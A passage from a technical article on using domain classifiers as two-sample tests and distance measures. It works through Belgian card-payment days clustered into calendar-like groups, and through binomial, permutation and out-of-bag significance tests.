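The MCC in the third row depends on how the classifier labels the 70% of payments that are equally common on both days. These labels don't affect the accuracy, but the MCC rises from 0.30 to 0.42 if the classifier assigns all of these payments to one day instead of splitting them evenly.

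The upper limit also gives a lower bound on the distance from an AUC, because it implies that TV is at least 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUC)). This holds for any classifier, since none can exceed the best possible AUC. For example, a true AUC of 0.76 guarantees a TV of at least about 0.31. In the other direction, Stein's *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* derives limits on the AUC when only the fractions of correct guesses at one threshold are known.

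Neither accuracy nor AUC is good at revealing a rare difference. Michel and Näf simulated 12 independent normal features, then replaced 1% of one distribution with records from a separate cluster. With 10,000 test records from each distribution, a random forest with the usual threshold of 0.5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.499, and the test did not detect the difference (p = 0.65). When they raised the threshold to 0.7, the forest assigned only 88 records to the altered distribution, 75 of them correctly, and the p-value fell to 0.0009.

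The true TV in this simulation is just under 0.01, so even the best possible classifier would have an AUC of at most 0.51. The useful evidence was in the few records with the most extreme scores. An analyst who searches for the best threshold on the held-out set must allow for that search, as Michel and Näf's "adaptive" bound does. For the same data, the adaptive bound gave a lower limit of 0.0022 on the TV, while their bound with the threshold fixed at 0.5 gave zero.

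### Is the score a distance?

A measure of difference is a metric, or a distance in the strict sense, if it meets three conditions. The distance from Monday to Tuesday must equal the distance from Tuesday to Monday. It must be zero when the two days have identical distributions, and only then. It must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means the distance from Monday to Wednesday can't be greater than the distance from Monday to Tuesday plus the distance from Tuesday to Wednesday.

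TV meets all three. The triangle inequality holds because, for any event, the change in probability from Monday to Wednesday is the change from Monday to Tuesday plus the change from Tuesday to Wednesday. Each of these changes is at most the TV for its pair of days, so their sum is at most the sum of the two TVs.

A score from a trained classifier, 2 × accuracy − 1, is only an estimate, and it can break the rules:

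- It can be negative. An accuracy of 0.49 gives −0.02. *Latent Two-Sample Testing* replaces negative values with zero, but then identical days get a score slightly above zero on average, because the positive errors remain.
- It is noisy. With 10,000 held-out records, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.01. Two identical days will rarely score exactly zero.
- It can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose shopping habits drift slowly, with a true distance of 0.04 between Monday and Tuesday, 0.04 between Tuesday and Wednesday, and 0.08 between Monday and Wednesday. A classifier might miss both small changes and score 0, but detect part of the larger one and score 0.06. Monday and Wednesday would then appear to be further apart than the two steps between them allow.

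Calling the score a distance is reasonable in everyday language, as long as nobody relies on small differences between scores. An algorithm that requires a true metric may give wrong results when given these scores.

### The proxy A-distance

Researchers in domain adaptation, who try to make models work on data that differs from their training data, use the same score under another name. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), wanted to predict how well a model trained on one kind of text would work on another. They rejected TV because it can't be estimated reliably from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions. If every payment has a different amount, we can define an event that contains all of Monday's recorded amounts and none of Sunday's, so the two samples have a TV of 1 even if they came from the same distribution.

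Their solution was the A-distance, an earlier idea that allows only a limited collection 𝒜 of events:

A-distance = 2 × sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, for events A in 𝒜

If 𝒜 contains the sets that a certain family of classifiers can mark out, such as all weighted sums of the features with a threshold, the A-distance depends on the lowest error in that family. The researchers therefore trained a classifier and used its error in the formula

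proxy A-distance = 2 × (1 − 2 × error)

The proxy A-distance is 2 × (2 × accuracy − 1), twice the score in the earlier sections. It runs from 0 for guessing to 2 for perfect separation. The shop chain's 65% accuracy gives a proxy A-distance of 0.60. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) confirm in *A theory of learning from different domains* that a distance based on a limited family of classifiers is never greater than the full L1 distance, which is 2 × TV.

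The score is a proxy because training may not find the best classifier in the family. In the shop chain, a weighted sum with a threshold can produce the rule "Monday if small and contactless, otherwise Sunday", which is right 57.5% of the time. Logistic regression chooses from the same family but is right only 50% of the time, because it minimises a smooth substitute for the error. Finding the best weighted sum is too hard to compute in general, so training usually relies on a substitute. If training always found the best classifier in a fixed family, the score would obey the triangle inequality for the same reason that TV does, but it could still be zero for two days with different distributions.

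In the 2006 experiments, the proxy A-distance between the same two sets of texts depended strongly on the features. The sets were financial news from the *Wall Street Journal* and summaries of biomedical papers, with 500,000 words of each. With the original three million features, the distance was 1.796, which corresponds to 95% accuracy. Compressing the features into 200 random combinations reduced it to 0.223, or 56% accuracy. A compression designed to give similar roles to words used similarly in both kinds of text reduced it to 0.211.

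The small distance did not ensure that a model would transfer well. A program trained to label parts of speech in financial news mislabelled 25% of the words in the biomedical text with the original features, 56% with the random combinations and 22% with the designed ones. The random combinations had made the two kinds of text look alike partly by discarding information the program needed.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) turned the idea into a method for training a neural network to learn features that a domain classifier cannot use to tell the datasets apart. The paper calculated the proxy A-distance from the error on held-out records. *TMT* (2025) applies the same measure to models that label the parts of an image.

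### When the days are completely separable

TV cannot exceed 1, so the score saturates, or stops rising, once a classifier can identify the day of every record. If all of Monday's payments are between 10 and 20 euros and all of Tuesday's are between 21 and 31 euros, the best accuracy is 100%. It is still 100% if Tuesday's are all between 1,000 and 1,010 euros, although the payments have changed far more.

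Other measures take into account how far apart the values are. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that one day's records would have to move to match the other's. With a single numerical feature and equal numbers of records, it is the average absolute difference between the two days' values after both are sorted and paired in order. If Monday's amounts are 5, 10 and 30 euros and Sunday's are 8, 12 and 40, the Wasserstein distance is (3 + 2 + 10) / 3 = 5 euros.

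Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the basis of the kernel test mentioned earlier, uses a kernel *k*(*x*, *y*), a function that measures how similar two records are:

MMD² = average *k* within Monday + average *k* within Sunday − 2 × average *k* between Monday and Sunday

If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. The Gaussian kernel is a common choice. It is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as records become less similar. The analyst sets a width that determines how fast it falls.

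The following table compares the measures for two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, as the gap between their means grows:

| Gap between means | Best accuracy | TV | Wasserstein | MMD, width 1 | MMD, width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.383 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.683 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.977 | 0.954 | 4 | 1.04 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 8 | 1.07 | 0.73 |
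| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 16 | 1.07 | 1.19 |

The Wasserstein distance keeps growing with the gap. Accuracy and TV are effectively at their maximum by a gap of 8, and MMD with the narrow kernel levels off at about the same point. MMD with the wide kernel still differs between gaps of 8 and 16, but it too would level off at much larger gaps.

The Wasserstein distance and kernel tests both require the analyst to decide how far apart any two card payments are, for example how many euros are equivalent to a switch from contactless to PIN. The Wasserstein distance also changes if the analyst measures amounts on a logarithmic scale instead of in euros. Lopez-Paz and Oquab object that the units of kernel tests such as MMD are hard to interpret. TV requires no measure of similarity between records, and it stays the same under any reversible change of units.

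TV also ignores distance when the change is tiny. If a shop raises every price from 9.99 to 10.00 euros, a classifier can separate the two days perfectly using the amount, so TV is 1, but the Wasserstein distance for the amount is only one cent. When a domain classifier scores close to 100%, computing the Wasserstein distance for each numerical feature is therefore useful because it shows how far the values have moved, in the feature's own units.

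## A full example: 92 days of Belgian card payments

Lucas and colleagues studied in-person shop payments made with Belgian cards between 1 March and 31 May 2015. Comparing each of the 92 days with every other gives 92 × 91 / 2 = 4,186 pairs, and the researchers trained a new domain classifier for each pair. They put the scores in a matrix with one row and one column per day, then grouped the days that were hard to tell apart. The groups closely followed the Belgian calendar, although the grouping algorithm had no access to it.

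### Building the matrix

Each payment had features describing the cardholder (age, gender and bank), the payment (amount, and PIN or contactless) and the terminal (country and type of merchant). The researchers could not list some other features because they were confidential. They took 20,000 payments from each day for training and 5,000 for testing. The number of payments varied between about 300,000 and 800,000 a day, and drawing equal samples kept this variation from affecting the scores.

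Each classifier was a random forest with 100 trees and at least 10 payments in each final group, and its score was the MCC.

Lucas and colleagues published the matrix as a coloured picture, with green for similar days and red for different ones. The colours follow centiles, so they show how each pair of days ranks among all the pairs, but not whether the most different pairs had an MCC of 0.4 or 0.9. In a longer account of the work, Lucas later plotted the average distance between groups of days on an axis marked from 0.2 to 0.9. This is weak evidence that even fairly similar days scored well above zero.

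The features are confidential, so readers can't check directly whether any of them leaked the date. Lucas and Jurgovsky list the day of the week, the full timestamp and the card's expiry date among the fields of a typical payment record. With either of the first two, the forests would have separated every Monday from every Tuesday. But Mondays and Tuesdays were similar, and a public holiday on a Thursday looked like a Sunday, so the forests can't have used either field, although a weaker leak could have gone unnoticed.

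### From a matrix to groups

The researchers first looked for patterns by eye and found four kinds of day. They worried that this might be biased, since anyone who knows the calendar expects weekends to stand out. So they also ran agglomerative clustering, an algorithm that builds groups from the bottom up:

1. Put each day in a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two closest clusters and merge them.
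3. Work out the distance from the new cluster to each of the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a single cluster contains all the days.

With 92 days, this takes 91 merges. A smaller example with invented scores for five days is easier to follow:

| | Tuesday | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Tuesday | | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Friday | | | 0.12 | 0.55 |
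| Saturday | | | | 0.45 |

Monday and Tuesday are closest, at 0.05, so they merge first. If we define the distance between two clusters as the average distance over all pairs with one day in each, Friday is (0.15 + 0.13) / 2 = 0.14 from the new cluster but only 0.12 from Saturday, so Friday and Saturday merge next. These two clusters are (0.15 + 0.30 + 0.13 + 0.28) / 4 = 0.215 apart, closer than either is to Sunday, so they merge third. Sunday joins last, at 0.545.

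A dendrogram is a tree diagram of these merges. The height of each junction is the distance at which the merge happened. Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the groups. A cut at 0.4 leaves Sunday on its own and the other four days together. A cut at 0.2 gives three groups: Monday with Tuesday, Friday with Saturday, and Sunday.

Friday would have joined Monday and Tuesday if its score against Saturday had been 0.15 instead of 0.12. A list of clusters does not show how close such decisions were.

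The rule for the distance between clusters is called the linkage, and averaging is one option. Single linkage takes the smallest distance between any day in one cluster and any day in the other, so it can put two very different days in the same cluster if a series of intermediate days connects them. Complete linkage takes the largest distance, which favours compact clusters. All three work on any table of differences, even one that violates the triangle inequality, as classifier scores can. Ward's method, another popular rule, assumes ordinary geometric distances. Lucas and colleagues do not report which linkage they used.

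Clustering days by the distances between them can recover the right groups when the groups are distinct enough. *A statistical framework for analyzing activity pattern from GPS data* (2025) tested this on the simulated movements of one person with two weekday routines and three weekend routines (going to the supermarket, going to the beach, or staying at home). Single-linkage clustering, run separately on weekdays and weekends, grouped every day with the others of its routine. Real shopping days overlap far more than a day at the beach and a day at home do.

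### Four kinds of day

Lucas and colleagues cut their tree at four clusters. Their table of results assigns the 92 days as follows:

| Group | Number of days | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Working days | 42 | 40 days from Monday to Thursday, and 2 Fridays |
| Saturdays and most Fridays | 24 | 13 Saturdays, 9 Fridays, Thursday 30 April and Wednesday 13 May |
| Sundays and public holidays | 18 | 14 Sundays, 6 April, 1 May, 14 May and 25 May |
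| Easter school holidays | 8 | 7 to 10 April and 13 to 16 April |

The researchers explain the groups by who is at work and which shops are open. Most shops are closed on Sundays and public holidays. On Saturdays, shops are open but most people are off work. During the school holidays, shops are open and most people are working, but some parents take time off to look after their children or travel with them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not examine which features separated the groups.

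Lucas had expected Fridays to fall in the same group as the other working days, but 9 of the 12 Fridays that were not public holidays fell in the same group as the Saturdays. Of the other three, 6 March and 24 April fell in the working-day group and 10 April fell in the school-holiday group.

The two midweek days in the Saturday group make sense in the same way. Thursday 30 April was the day before Labour Day, and Wednesday 13 May was the day before Ascension Day. Like most Fridays, both were working days followed by a day off, and people may shop differently on such days.

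All 18 days in the Sunday group were Sundays or public holidays. Lucas also calls one of them, Monday 6 April, unexpected and describes it as the first Monday of the spring holidays, overlooking that it was a public holiday in Belgium. Easter Sunday fell on 5 April in 2015, so 6 April was Easter Monday.

Work on electricity use supports the idea that public holidays resemble Sundays. *Advancing Standard Load Profiles with Data-Driven Techniques and Recent Datasets* (2025) trained a random forest to recognise workdays, Saturdays and Sundays from their electricity consumption. The forest was right for 96% of days. When given public holidays, it labelled most of them as Sundays.

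The days can be sorted by calendar into four groups: Sundays and public holidays, Saturdays, weekdays in the school holidays, and all other weekdays. The clustering agrees with this sorting for 81 of the 92 days. It put the other 11, nine Fridays and the two days before public holidays, in the Saturday group.

### Was four the right number?

Agglomerative clustering produces a grouping for every number of clusters from 92 down to 1, and the analyst must choose how many to use. Analysts often use the elbow method, plotting the merge distance against the number of clusters and looking for the point where a steep fall gives way to a gentle one. In the five-day example, the merge distances from last to first are 0.545, 0.215, 0.12 and 0.05. The biggest fall is from 0.545 to 0.215, which suggests stopping at two clusters.

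Lucas and colleagues report that the sharp fall in their data ended at four clusters. In the longer account, Lucas puts the end at five and acknowledges that this would favour five groups. Lucas still keeps four because the distance fell a good deal between three clusters and four, and because four groups matched the calendar patterns the researchers had already seen.

The second reason is circular. If the researchers chose four groups because the calendar suggested it, then finding four groups is no evidence that shopping follows the calendar. Neither account describes what a fifth group would have contained. It might have separated Fridays from Saturdays, which would have matched the calendar even better, or split the working days in a way that matched no calendar pattern.

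Which days fall in each group is much better evidence than how many groups there are. Asking for four clusters does not force an algorithm to put a Thursday, a Friday and two Mondays with the Sundays, or to group eight school-holiday weekdays together. The calendar pattern would still be visible in the table if the researchers had cut the tree into three or five groups, because that would only merge two of the groups or split one.

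### Missing checks

Lucas and colleagues report no p-values, but this hardly matters for most pairs. With 5,000 held-out payments from each day, a score of 0.2 for a single pair would be overwhelming evidence of a difference. P-values would be more useful for the most similar pairs, though they would need to be corrected for the false alarms that come from testing 4,186 pairs.

More seriously, the study does not report repeated draws. Each day's row depends on which payments were randomly drawn for its samples, and the forests are random too. If the study used one sample per day for all 91 of that day's comparisons (it does not specify), an unusual sample would have shifted the whole row. Drawing new samples, rebuilding the matrix and repeating the clustering a few dozen times would have shown which days changed groups. The Fridays are the obvious candidates, and the two that joined the working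 days may have been almost as close to another group.

The study also lacks a baseline from within a single day. An analyst can get one by drawing two separate samples from the same Tuesday, labelling them as if they came from different days, and training the same kind of forest. The score should be close to 0. If it were 0.1, something other than a change in shopping would be raising the score.

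Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022) used this kind of control in *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*. They studied recordings from the visual cortex of mice that watched the same 30-second film ten times in each of three sessions, at least a day apart. A linear classifier identified which of two sessions a response came from with 68% accuracy. Its accuracy was 51% for the first half of a session against the second, and 45% for odd against even showings of the film. Both controls were at chance level, so the 68% reflected a change between sessions rather than a flaw in the procedure.

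Lucas and colleagues used only one type of classifier, and another type might have put some borderline days in different groups. The main groups would probably still have appeared, since closing most shops directly changes the mix of merchants.

### Using the type of day to detect fraud

The researchers then tested whether the groups could improve fraud detection. They gave each payment an extra feature recording which of the four types of day it fell on, and trained random forests with and without this feature. They trained each forest on seven consecutive days, skipped the next seven to allow for the delay in fraud labels, and tested it on the seven days after that. They did this five times.

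Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are frauds, and recall is the share of frauds that the system flags. The curve shows how precision changes as the system flags more payments, and the area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. About 4 in 10,000 of these payments were frauds, so a system that ranked payments at random would score about 0.0004.

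| Test week (2015) | Without type of day | With type of day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 22 March | 0.190 | 0.175 | −0.015 |
| 23 to 29 March | 0.288 | 0.303 | +0.015 |
| 30 March to 5 April | 0.131 | 0.142 | +0.011 |
| 6 to 12 April | 0.256 | 0.273 | +0.017 |
| 13 to 19 April | 0.131 | 0.126 | −0.005 |
| Average | 0.199 | 0.204 | +0.005 |

The feature helped in three weeks and hurt in two, and the average gain, which Lucas and colleagues describe as an improvement of 2.5%, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.006. The ordinary AUC rose from 0.946 to 0.949, improving in the same three weeks and falling in the same two. Lucas later called the gain weak and inconsistent from week to week, and found no sign that it was related to the calendar.

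The dates of the training weeks give another reason for doubt. The school-holiday type occurs only between 7 and 16 April, and the last training week ended on 5 April, so no forest was trained on payments of that type. The largest gain still came in the week of 6 to 12 April, when four of the seven days were of the school-holiday type. That gain therefore did not come from learning how fraud behaves in the school holidays.

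The design also has a mild leak, because the clustering that assigned each day to a type used all 92 days, including the test weeks. The effect is probably small, since the clustering used no fraud labels, but a live system would not have had these groups available in March. A calendar could have provided nearly the same information, and the study did not compare the new feature with a simple flag for weekends and holidays.

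The researchers warn that the improvement might disappear with a richer set of features. In separate tests on the same shop payments, Lucas added four features that summarised the cardholder's payments over the previous 24 hours. These raised a random forest's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.082 to 0.144, more than ten times the earlier improvement. Information about how shoppers behave differently on Sundays apparently adds little to what a fraud model can learn from a cardholder's recent history.

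### Later matrices between dates

Several later studies have compared many dates or periods with one another, but most didn't use a domain classifier's scores to do so. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) uses MMD to compute a matrix of distances between dates in an insurance dataset. The matrix shows a weekly cycle, a yearly cycle and a long-term trend. The Belgian payments cover only three months, which is too short to reveal a yearly cycle. Working days from early March and late May ended up in the same group, so any trend was weaker than the weekly pattern.

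A change in record-keeping can produce groups as clear as those the calendar produces in the Belgian data. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) compared the years 2008 to 2019 in the records of 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital. They estimated the distribution of the data in each year, measured the distances between these distributions, and clustered the years with complete linkage. The years fell into two groups, 2008 to 2014 and 2015 to 2019. The researchers attribute the split mainly to the hospital's switch in 2015 to a new system of codes for diagnoses and procedures. The split appeared even though they had already translated both sets of codes into common categories.

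The same researchers also tested whether the groups matched changes in a model's performance, which the Belgian study did not do. They trained a model to predict deaths in hospital on each year's data, tested it on every other year, and clustered the years again by these results. For one measure, the share of deaths that a random forest correctly predicted, the groups were 2008 to 2013 and 2014 to 2019. Only 2014 was in a different group than before, and a statistical test of the match gave a p-value of 0.02. However, the test treats the 12 years as independent, so any two quantities that each changed once near the middle of the period would pass it, even if they were unrelated.

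*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) also tabulates a model's performance across periods. Each row of its "temporal drift matrix" is a model trained on all data up to a certain date, and each column is a test period. The paper includes matrices for school portraits from 1905 to 2013, online product reviews and scientific abstracts. Unlike the Belgian matrix, these require correct labels for the model's task in every cell, and a fraud team would have to wait for those labels. They are also asymmetric, because a model trained on the past and tested on the future can perform differently from one trained on the future and tested on the past, whereas a domain classifier's score for two days is the same whichever day comes first.

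Both kinds of comparison can be useful together. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) split a collection of online comments into five four-month periods, cut each to 5,007 comments, trained a moderation model on each period, and tested it on all the others. It also measured how similar the vocabulary was between each pair of periods, to help explain where the models' performance dropped.

Studies that do use a domain classifier tend to compare everything with one reference period, which fills a single row of the matrix. *SHIFT15M* (Kimura, Nakamura and Saito, 2021) trained classifiers to tell images of clothes posted on a Japanese fashion site in 2010 from those posted in each year from 2011 to 2020. Years close to 2010 were hard to distinguish from it and later years were easier, which the paper attributes to gradual changes in fashion. A row like this can show how far each year has moved from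 2010, but not whether 2019 and 2020 resemble each other, because two years can be equally far from 2010 and still differ if fashion moved in different directions.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compares only two periods. A classifier separated emergency department visits in 2016 and 2017 from those in 2018 to 2023 with an AUC of 0.701. Because the six later years are pooled, this result doesn't show whether the change was gradual or sudden, or which years contributed most.

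The closest recent counterpart in card fraud is *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026), which compared the first 60% of a series of card transactions, the training period, with four later windows of 59,054 transactions each. Classification accuracy was 0.68 for the earliest window, 0.69 for the next and 0.70 for the last two. The earliest window therefore already differed noticeably from the training period, and the later windows differed from that period only slightly more.

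Ozechi then added the fraud label to the classifier's inputs to test whether the link between features and fraud had also changed. Accuracy stayed almost the same, and the improvement was not significant in any window when compared with 200 random shuffles. But only 3% to 4% of the transactions in each window were frauds, so the label could not have added much accuracy even if the fraudsters had changed their methods considerably.

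## Testing whether the score is better than chance

Each comparison in the Belgian study had 10,000 held-out payments, 5,000 from each day. Even if two days had identical distributions, the classifier would seldom label exactly 5,000 of them correctly. To decide whether a score is evidence of a difference, the analyst has to work out how far scores differ from 50% by chance.

### The binomial test

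For samples of equal size, Lopez-Paz and Oquab use the binomial distribution to test whether the accuracy is better than chance. If P = Q, each guess about a held-out record is right with probability ½, whatever rule the classifier has learned. The number of correct guesses among *n* independent held-out records then has the same distribution as the number of heads in *n* fair coin flips. The accuracy therefore has mean ½ and variance 1/(4*n*), and is approximately normal for large *n*.

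With *n* = 10,000, the standard deviation is √(1/40,000) = 0.005. A normal variable lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, so the threshold for a test at the 0.05 level is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.005, or about 0.508. This corresponds to an MCC of only 0.016. The test is one-sided because only an accuracy above 50% suggests that the classifier has found a difference.

The coin-flip model assumes that chance decides which day each held-out record comes from. If the analyst instead takes exactly 5,000 records from each day, the model can overestimate the variance of the accuracy, which makes the test too conservative. If P = Q and the classifier guesses "Monday" for a fraction *a* of all payments, its accuracy has variance *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*, which equals 1/(4*n*) when *a* = ½ and is smaller otherwise. A classifier that guesses "Monday" 90% of the time has a standard deviation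 of 0.003 instead of 0.005. Hediger and colleagues therefore estimate the variance from the classifier's error rates on the two days, and show that the resulting test has at least as much power as one that uses the overall error.

### The chance of detecting a difference

Now suppose the days do differ, and the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε. The held-out accuracy is then roughly normal with mean ½ + ε and variance (¼ − ε²)/*n*, and the power is the probability that it lands above the threshold. Lopez-Paz and Oquab obtain

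power = Φ( (ε√*n* − *z*/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*, and *z* is 1.645 for a test at the 0.05 level.

If the true accuracy is 0.51 and there are 10,000 held-out records, then ε√*n* = 0.01 × 100 = 1 and *z*/2 = 0.822. The power is Φ(0.178 / 0.49990) = Φ(0.355), or about 0.64, so the test would miss this difference roughly one time in three.

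Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of held-out records needed for a power of 80%:

| True accuracy | Held-out records needed |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 15,500 |
| 0.52 | 3,900 |
| 0.55 | 620 |
| 0.60 | 150 |
| 0.65 | 67 |

Halving the distance from chance roughly quadruples the number of records.

The classifier cannot learn from held-out records, so the analyst has to trade ε against *n*. Suppose there are 50,000 payments across the two days. A forest trained on 40,000 of them has a true accuracy of 0.512, and testing it on the other 10,000 gives a power of 78%. Training on only 25,000 lowers the true accuracy to 0.510, but the held-out set grows to 25,000 and the power rises to 94%.

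*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) calculates the best split between training and test records for a linear classifier and normally distributed features with known covariances. When the two samples are the same size, an even split gives the test the most power. By their formula, an 80/20 split has the same effect as losing a fifth of all the records. In their setting, the number of features is comparable to the number of records, so more training data always improves the classifier. A forest trained on tens of thousands of payments with twenty features may stop improving much sooner, which would favour holding out more than half the records.

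The 80/20 split still made sense for the Belgian study, which aimed to measure differences between days. A better classifier brings the score closer to the true distance, and 10,000 held-out payments were enough to make the score precise.

### Shuffling the labels

The binomial formula applies only to accuracy. A permutation test works for any score, including the AUC and the MCC. If two days have the same distribution, the day labels are arbitrary, so any reshuffling of them is as likely as the real arrangement. The analyst shuffles the labels many times, computes the score each time, and checks where the real score ranks. With *K* shuffles,

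p-value = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (*K* + 1)

Kim and colleagues describe two versions:

- In a half-permutation test, the analyst trains the classifier once and shuffles only the labels of the held-out records. The guesses stay the same, so each shuffle takes almost no time.
- In a full-permutation test, the analyst shuffles all the labels, splits the records again, and trains and scores a new classifier after every shuffle.

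Both versions keep the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level, however few records there are. Their power approaches 100% as the number of records grows, provided the classifier's true accuracy stays at least a fixed margin above 50%. Kim and colleagues suggest that full permutation may be somewhat more powerful, because retraining lets the shuffled accuracies take more values and can produce a less conservative threshold. But full permutation also takes much more computation, since running 100 shuffles for each of the 4,186 Belgian pairs would mean training another 418,600 forests.

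The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 19 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/20 = 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01. Kim and colleagues prove that about 20 shuffles are enough for a test at the 0.05 level to work in principle, but with so few, a borderline result can depend on which shuffles were drawn.

Full permutation also allows testing without a held-out set. A classifier's accuracy on its own training records is far too high, but so is its accuracy after every shuffle, so the comparison remains fair. When Kim and colleagues tried this with 200 records from each distribution and 200 features, the test had slightly less power than one with a held-out set. In further simulations with fewer features or fewer records, it tended to have more. Accuracy on the training records can be used only for testing, not for measuring how much the days differ.

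### Cross-validated and out-of-bag scores

Cross-validation is another way to use every record. In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the records into five parts and uses each part to test a classifier trained on the other four. Each record is used to test one classifier and train the other four, so the guesses are no longer independent and the binomial formula can be wrong.

For example, suppose half of the payments on each day are small and half are large, and the classifier can choose only between the rule "small means Monday, large means Sunday" and its reverse. The analyst uses two-fold cross-validation, holding out a different half of the records each time.

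If small payments are, by chance, slightly more common on Monday in both halves, the rule the classifier learns from each half works on the other, and both scores are above 50%. If they are more common on Monday in one half but less common in the other, both scores are below 50%. Because the two scores rise and fall together, their average varies more than the binomial formula predicts. With many records, the threshold that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 9.5% of the time.

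Cross-validation can also shift the average score. Suppose there are 1,000 payments from each day and the analyst leaves out one at a time. When the analyst leaves out a Monday payment, the training set has 999 payments from Monday and 1,000 from Sunday. A classifier that finds no useful feature and predicts the more common day will wrongly predict Sunday. The same error happens in reverse for every Sunday payment, so the classifier's accuracy will be 0%, not the 50% that the formula assumes.

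The out-of-bag score of a random forest has similar problems. The trees that leave out one payment have trained on many of the others, and those payments count towards the same score. Hediger and colleagues conclude that it is unclear what distribution the out-of-bag error follows when P = Q, so their hypoRF test finds it by shuffling:

1. Train a forest on all the records, compute the out-of-bag error for each day, and average the two errors.
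2. Shuffle the day labels, train a new forest, and compute the same average. Repeat this many times (they used 100 shuffles in their simulations).
3. Compare the original error with the shuffled ones. A low rank is evidence that the days differ.

One application of hypoRF compared 57 breast cancer patients who had developed early metastases with 111 who had not, using the activity of 2,905 genes. The p-value was 0.0099, or 1/101, the smallest value that 100 shuffles can produce. The real labels scored better than every shuffle, but the test cannot show how far the evidence exceeded the significance threshold.

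Hediger and colleagues also derived a version that needs no shuffling. It averages the out-of-bag errors of several forests, each trained on a small random subset, and this average is approximately normal. In a simulation with 6,000 records, they trained 17 forests on 163 records each. This test detected the difference in 61% of runs, while an ordinary held-out test with a random forest detected it every time. The small subsets make the mathematics manageable but leave each forest too little data to learn from.

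### When payments are not independent

Both the binomial formula and ordinary shuffling assume independent records. Card payments violate this whenever one person makes several similar payments.

Suppose each cardholder in the held-out set made *m* payments, all on the same day. Let ρ be the correlation between the classifier being right about one of these payments and being right about another by the same person. The variance of the accuracy is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times the value the formula gives. With four payments per person and ρ = 0.5, this factor is 2.5. For 10,000 held-out payments, the standard deviation rises from 0.005 to 0.0079, and an accuracy above 0.508 occurs by chance about 15% of the time instead of 5%. Keeping the false-positive rate at 5% requires a threshold of 0.513.

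People who shop on both days have the opposite effect. If someone buys the same lunch on Monday and Tuesday, the classifier predicts the same day both times and is right exactly once. Such pairs make the accuracy vary less than the formula implies, so the test rejects the null hypothesis too rarely.

Shuffling individual payments does not solve the problem, because it scatters each person's payments across both days. The shuffled datasets therefore lack the dependence that the real one has, and their scores vary by the wrong amount. The error is worst if the classifier can recognise people from the training set in the held-out set and so score close to 100%. After a shuffle, recognising someone no longer reveals the day, and the score falls to about 50%. The test would then almost certainly report a difference even if shopping had not changed.

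The remedy is to shuffle the day labels by cardholder. For each person, the analyst flips a coin and, on heads, swaps the Sunday and Monday labels on all of that person's payments. This keeps each person's payments together, and it is valid if cardholders behave independently of one another and their habits do not depend on the day. If the split allows the classifier to recognise people, the analyst must retrain it after each shuffle. The real and shuffled scores will then all be close to 100%, which prevents false alarms but also hides real differences, so splitting by cardholder, as described earlier, is still necessary for power.

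A storm, a football match or a network fault creates a different kind of dependence, because it affects every payment that day. If it rains on Tuesday, Tuesday's payments may well differ from Monday's, and a test that detects this difference is correct. But the result does not show that Tuesdays generally differ from Mondays. To test that, each day counts as one observation, no matter how many payments it contains.

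The analyst needs several days of each kind and should shuffle the labels of whole days. One Monday and one Tuesday can be divided into two groups in only one way, so no test is possible. Three Mondays and three Tuesdays allow ten divisions (swapping the names of the groups does not change the score), and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. Four of each allow 35 divisions and a p-value as low as 0.029. The held-out set should also consist of whole days, so that the classifier has to learn what Tuesdays have in common rather than what happened on one of them. If bad weather tends to last several days, the analyst should keep each week together and swap the labels of all its days at once.

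### What accuracy throws away

Accuracy depends only on whether each guess is right, so giving a Monday payment a 51% probability of coming from Monday scores the same as giving it 99%. Holding out data for testing also keeps many records out of training. Kim and colleagues, in a paper first published in shorter form in 2016, calculated how much power the test loses through these two choices in a case where the best possible test is known.

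Kim and colleagues compared two normal distributions with the same covariance but different means. They studied samples in which the number of features grows in proportion to the number of records and the difference in means is so small that even the best classifier's accuracy approaches 50%. Hotelling's test detects such a difference directly by measuring the gap between the two average records relative to the features' spread and correlations. Fisher's linear discriminant uses the same quantities to build a classifier, which guesses the day by checking whether a weighted sum of the features is above or below a threshold.

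In this setting, the power of both tests depends in the same way on the number of records, the number of features and the size of the difference. The accuracy test achieves the optimal rate and is worse than Hotelling's test only by a constant factor. Its relative efficiency is 1/√π (0.564), so it needs at least √π (1.77) times as many records for the same power. If Hotelling's test has 80% power at the 0.05 level, the accuracy test has only about 40% with the same records.

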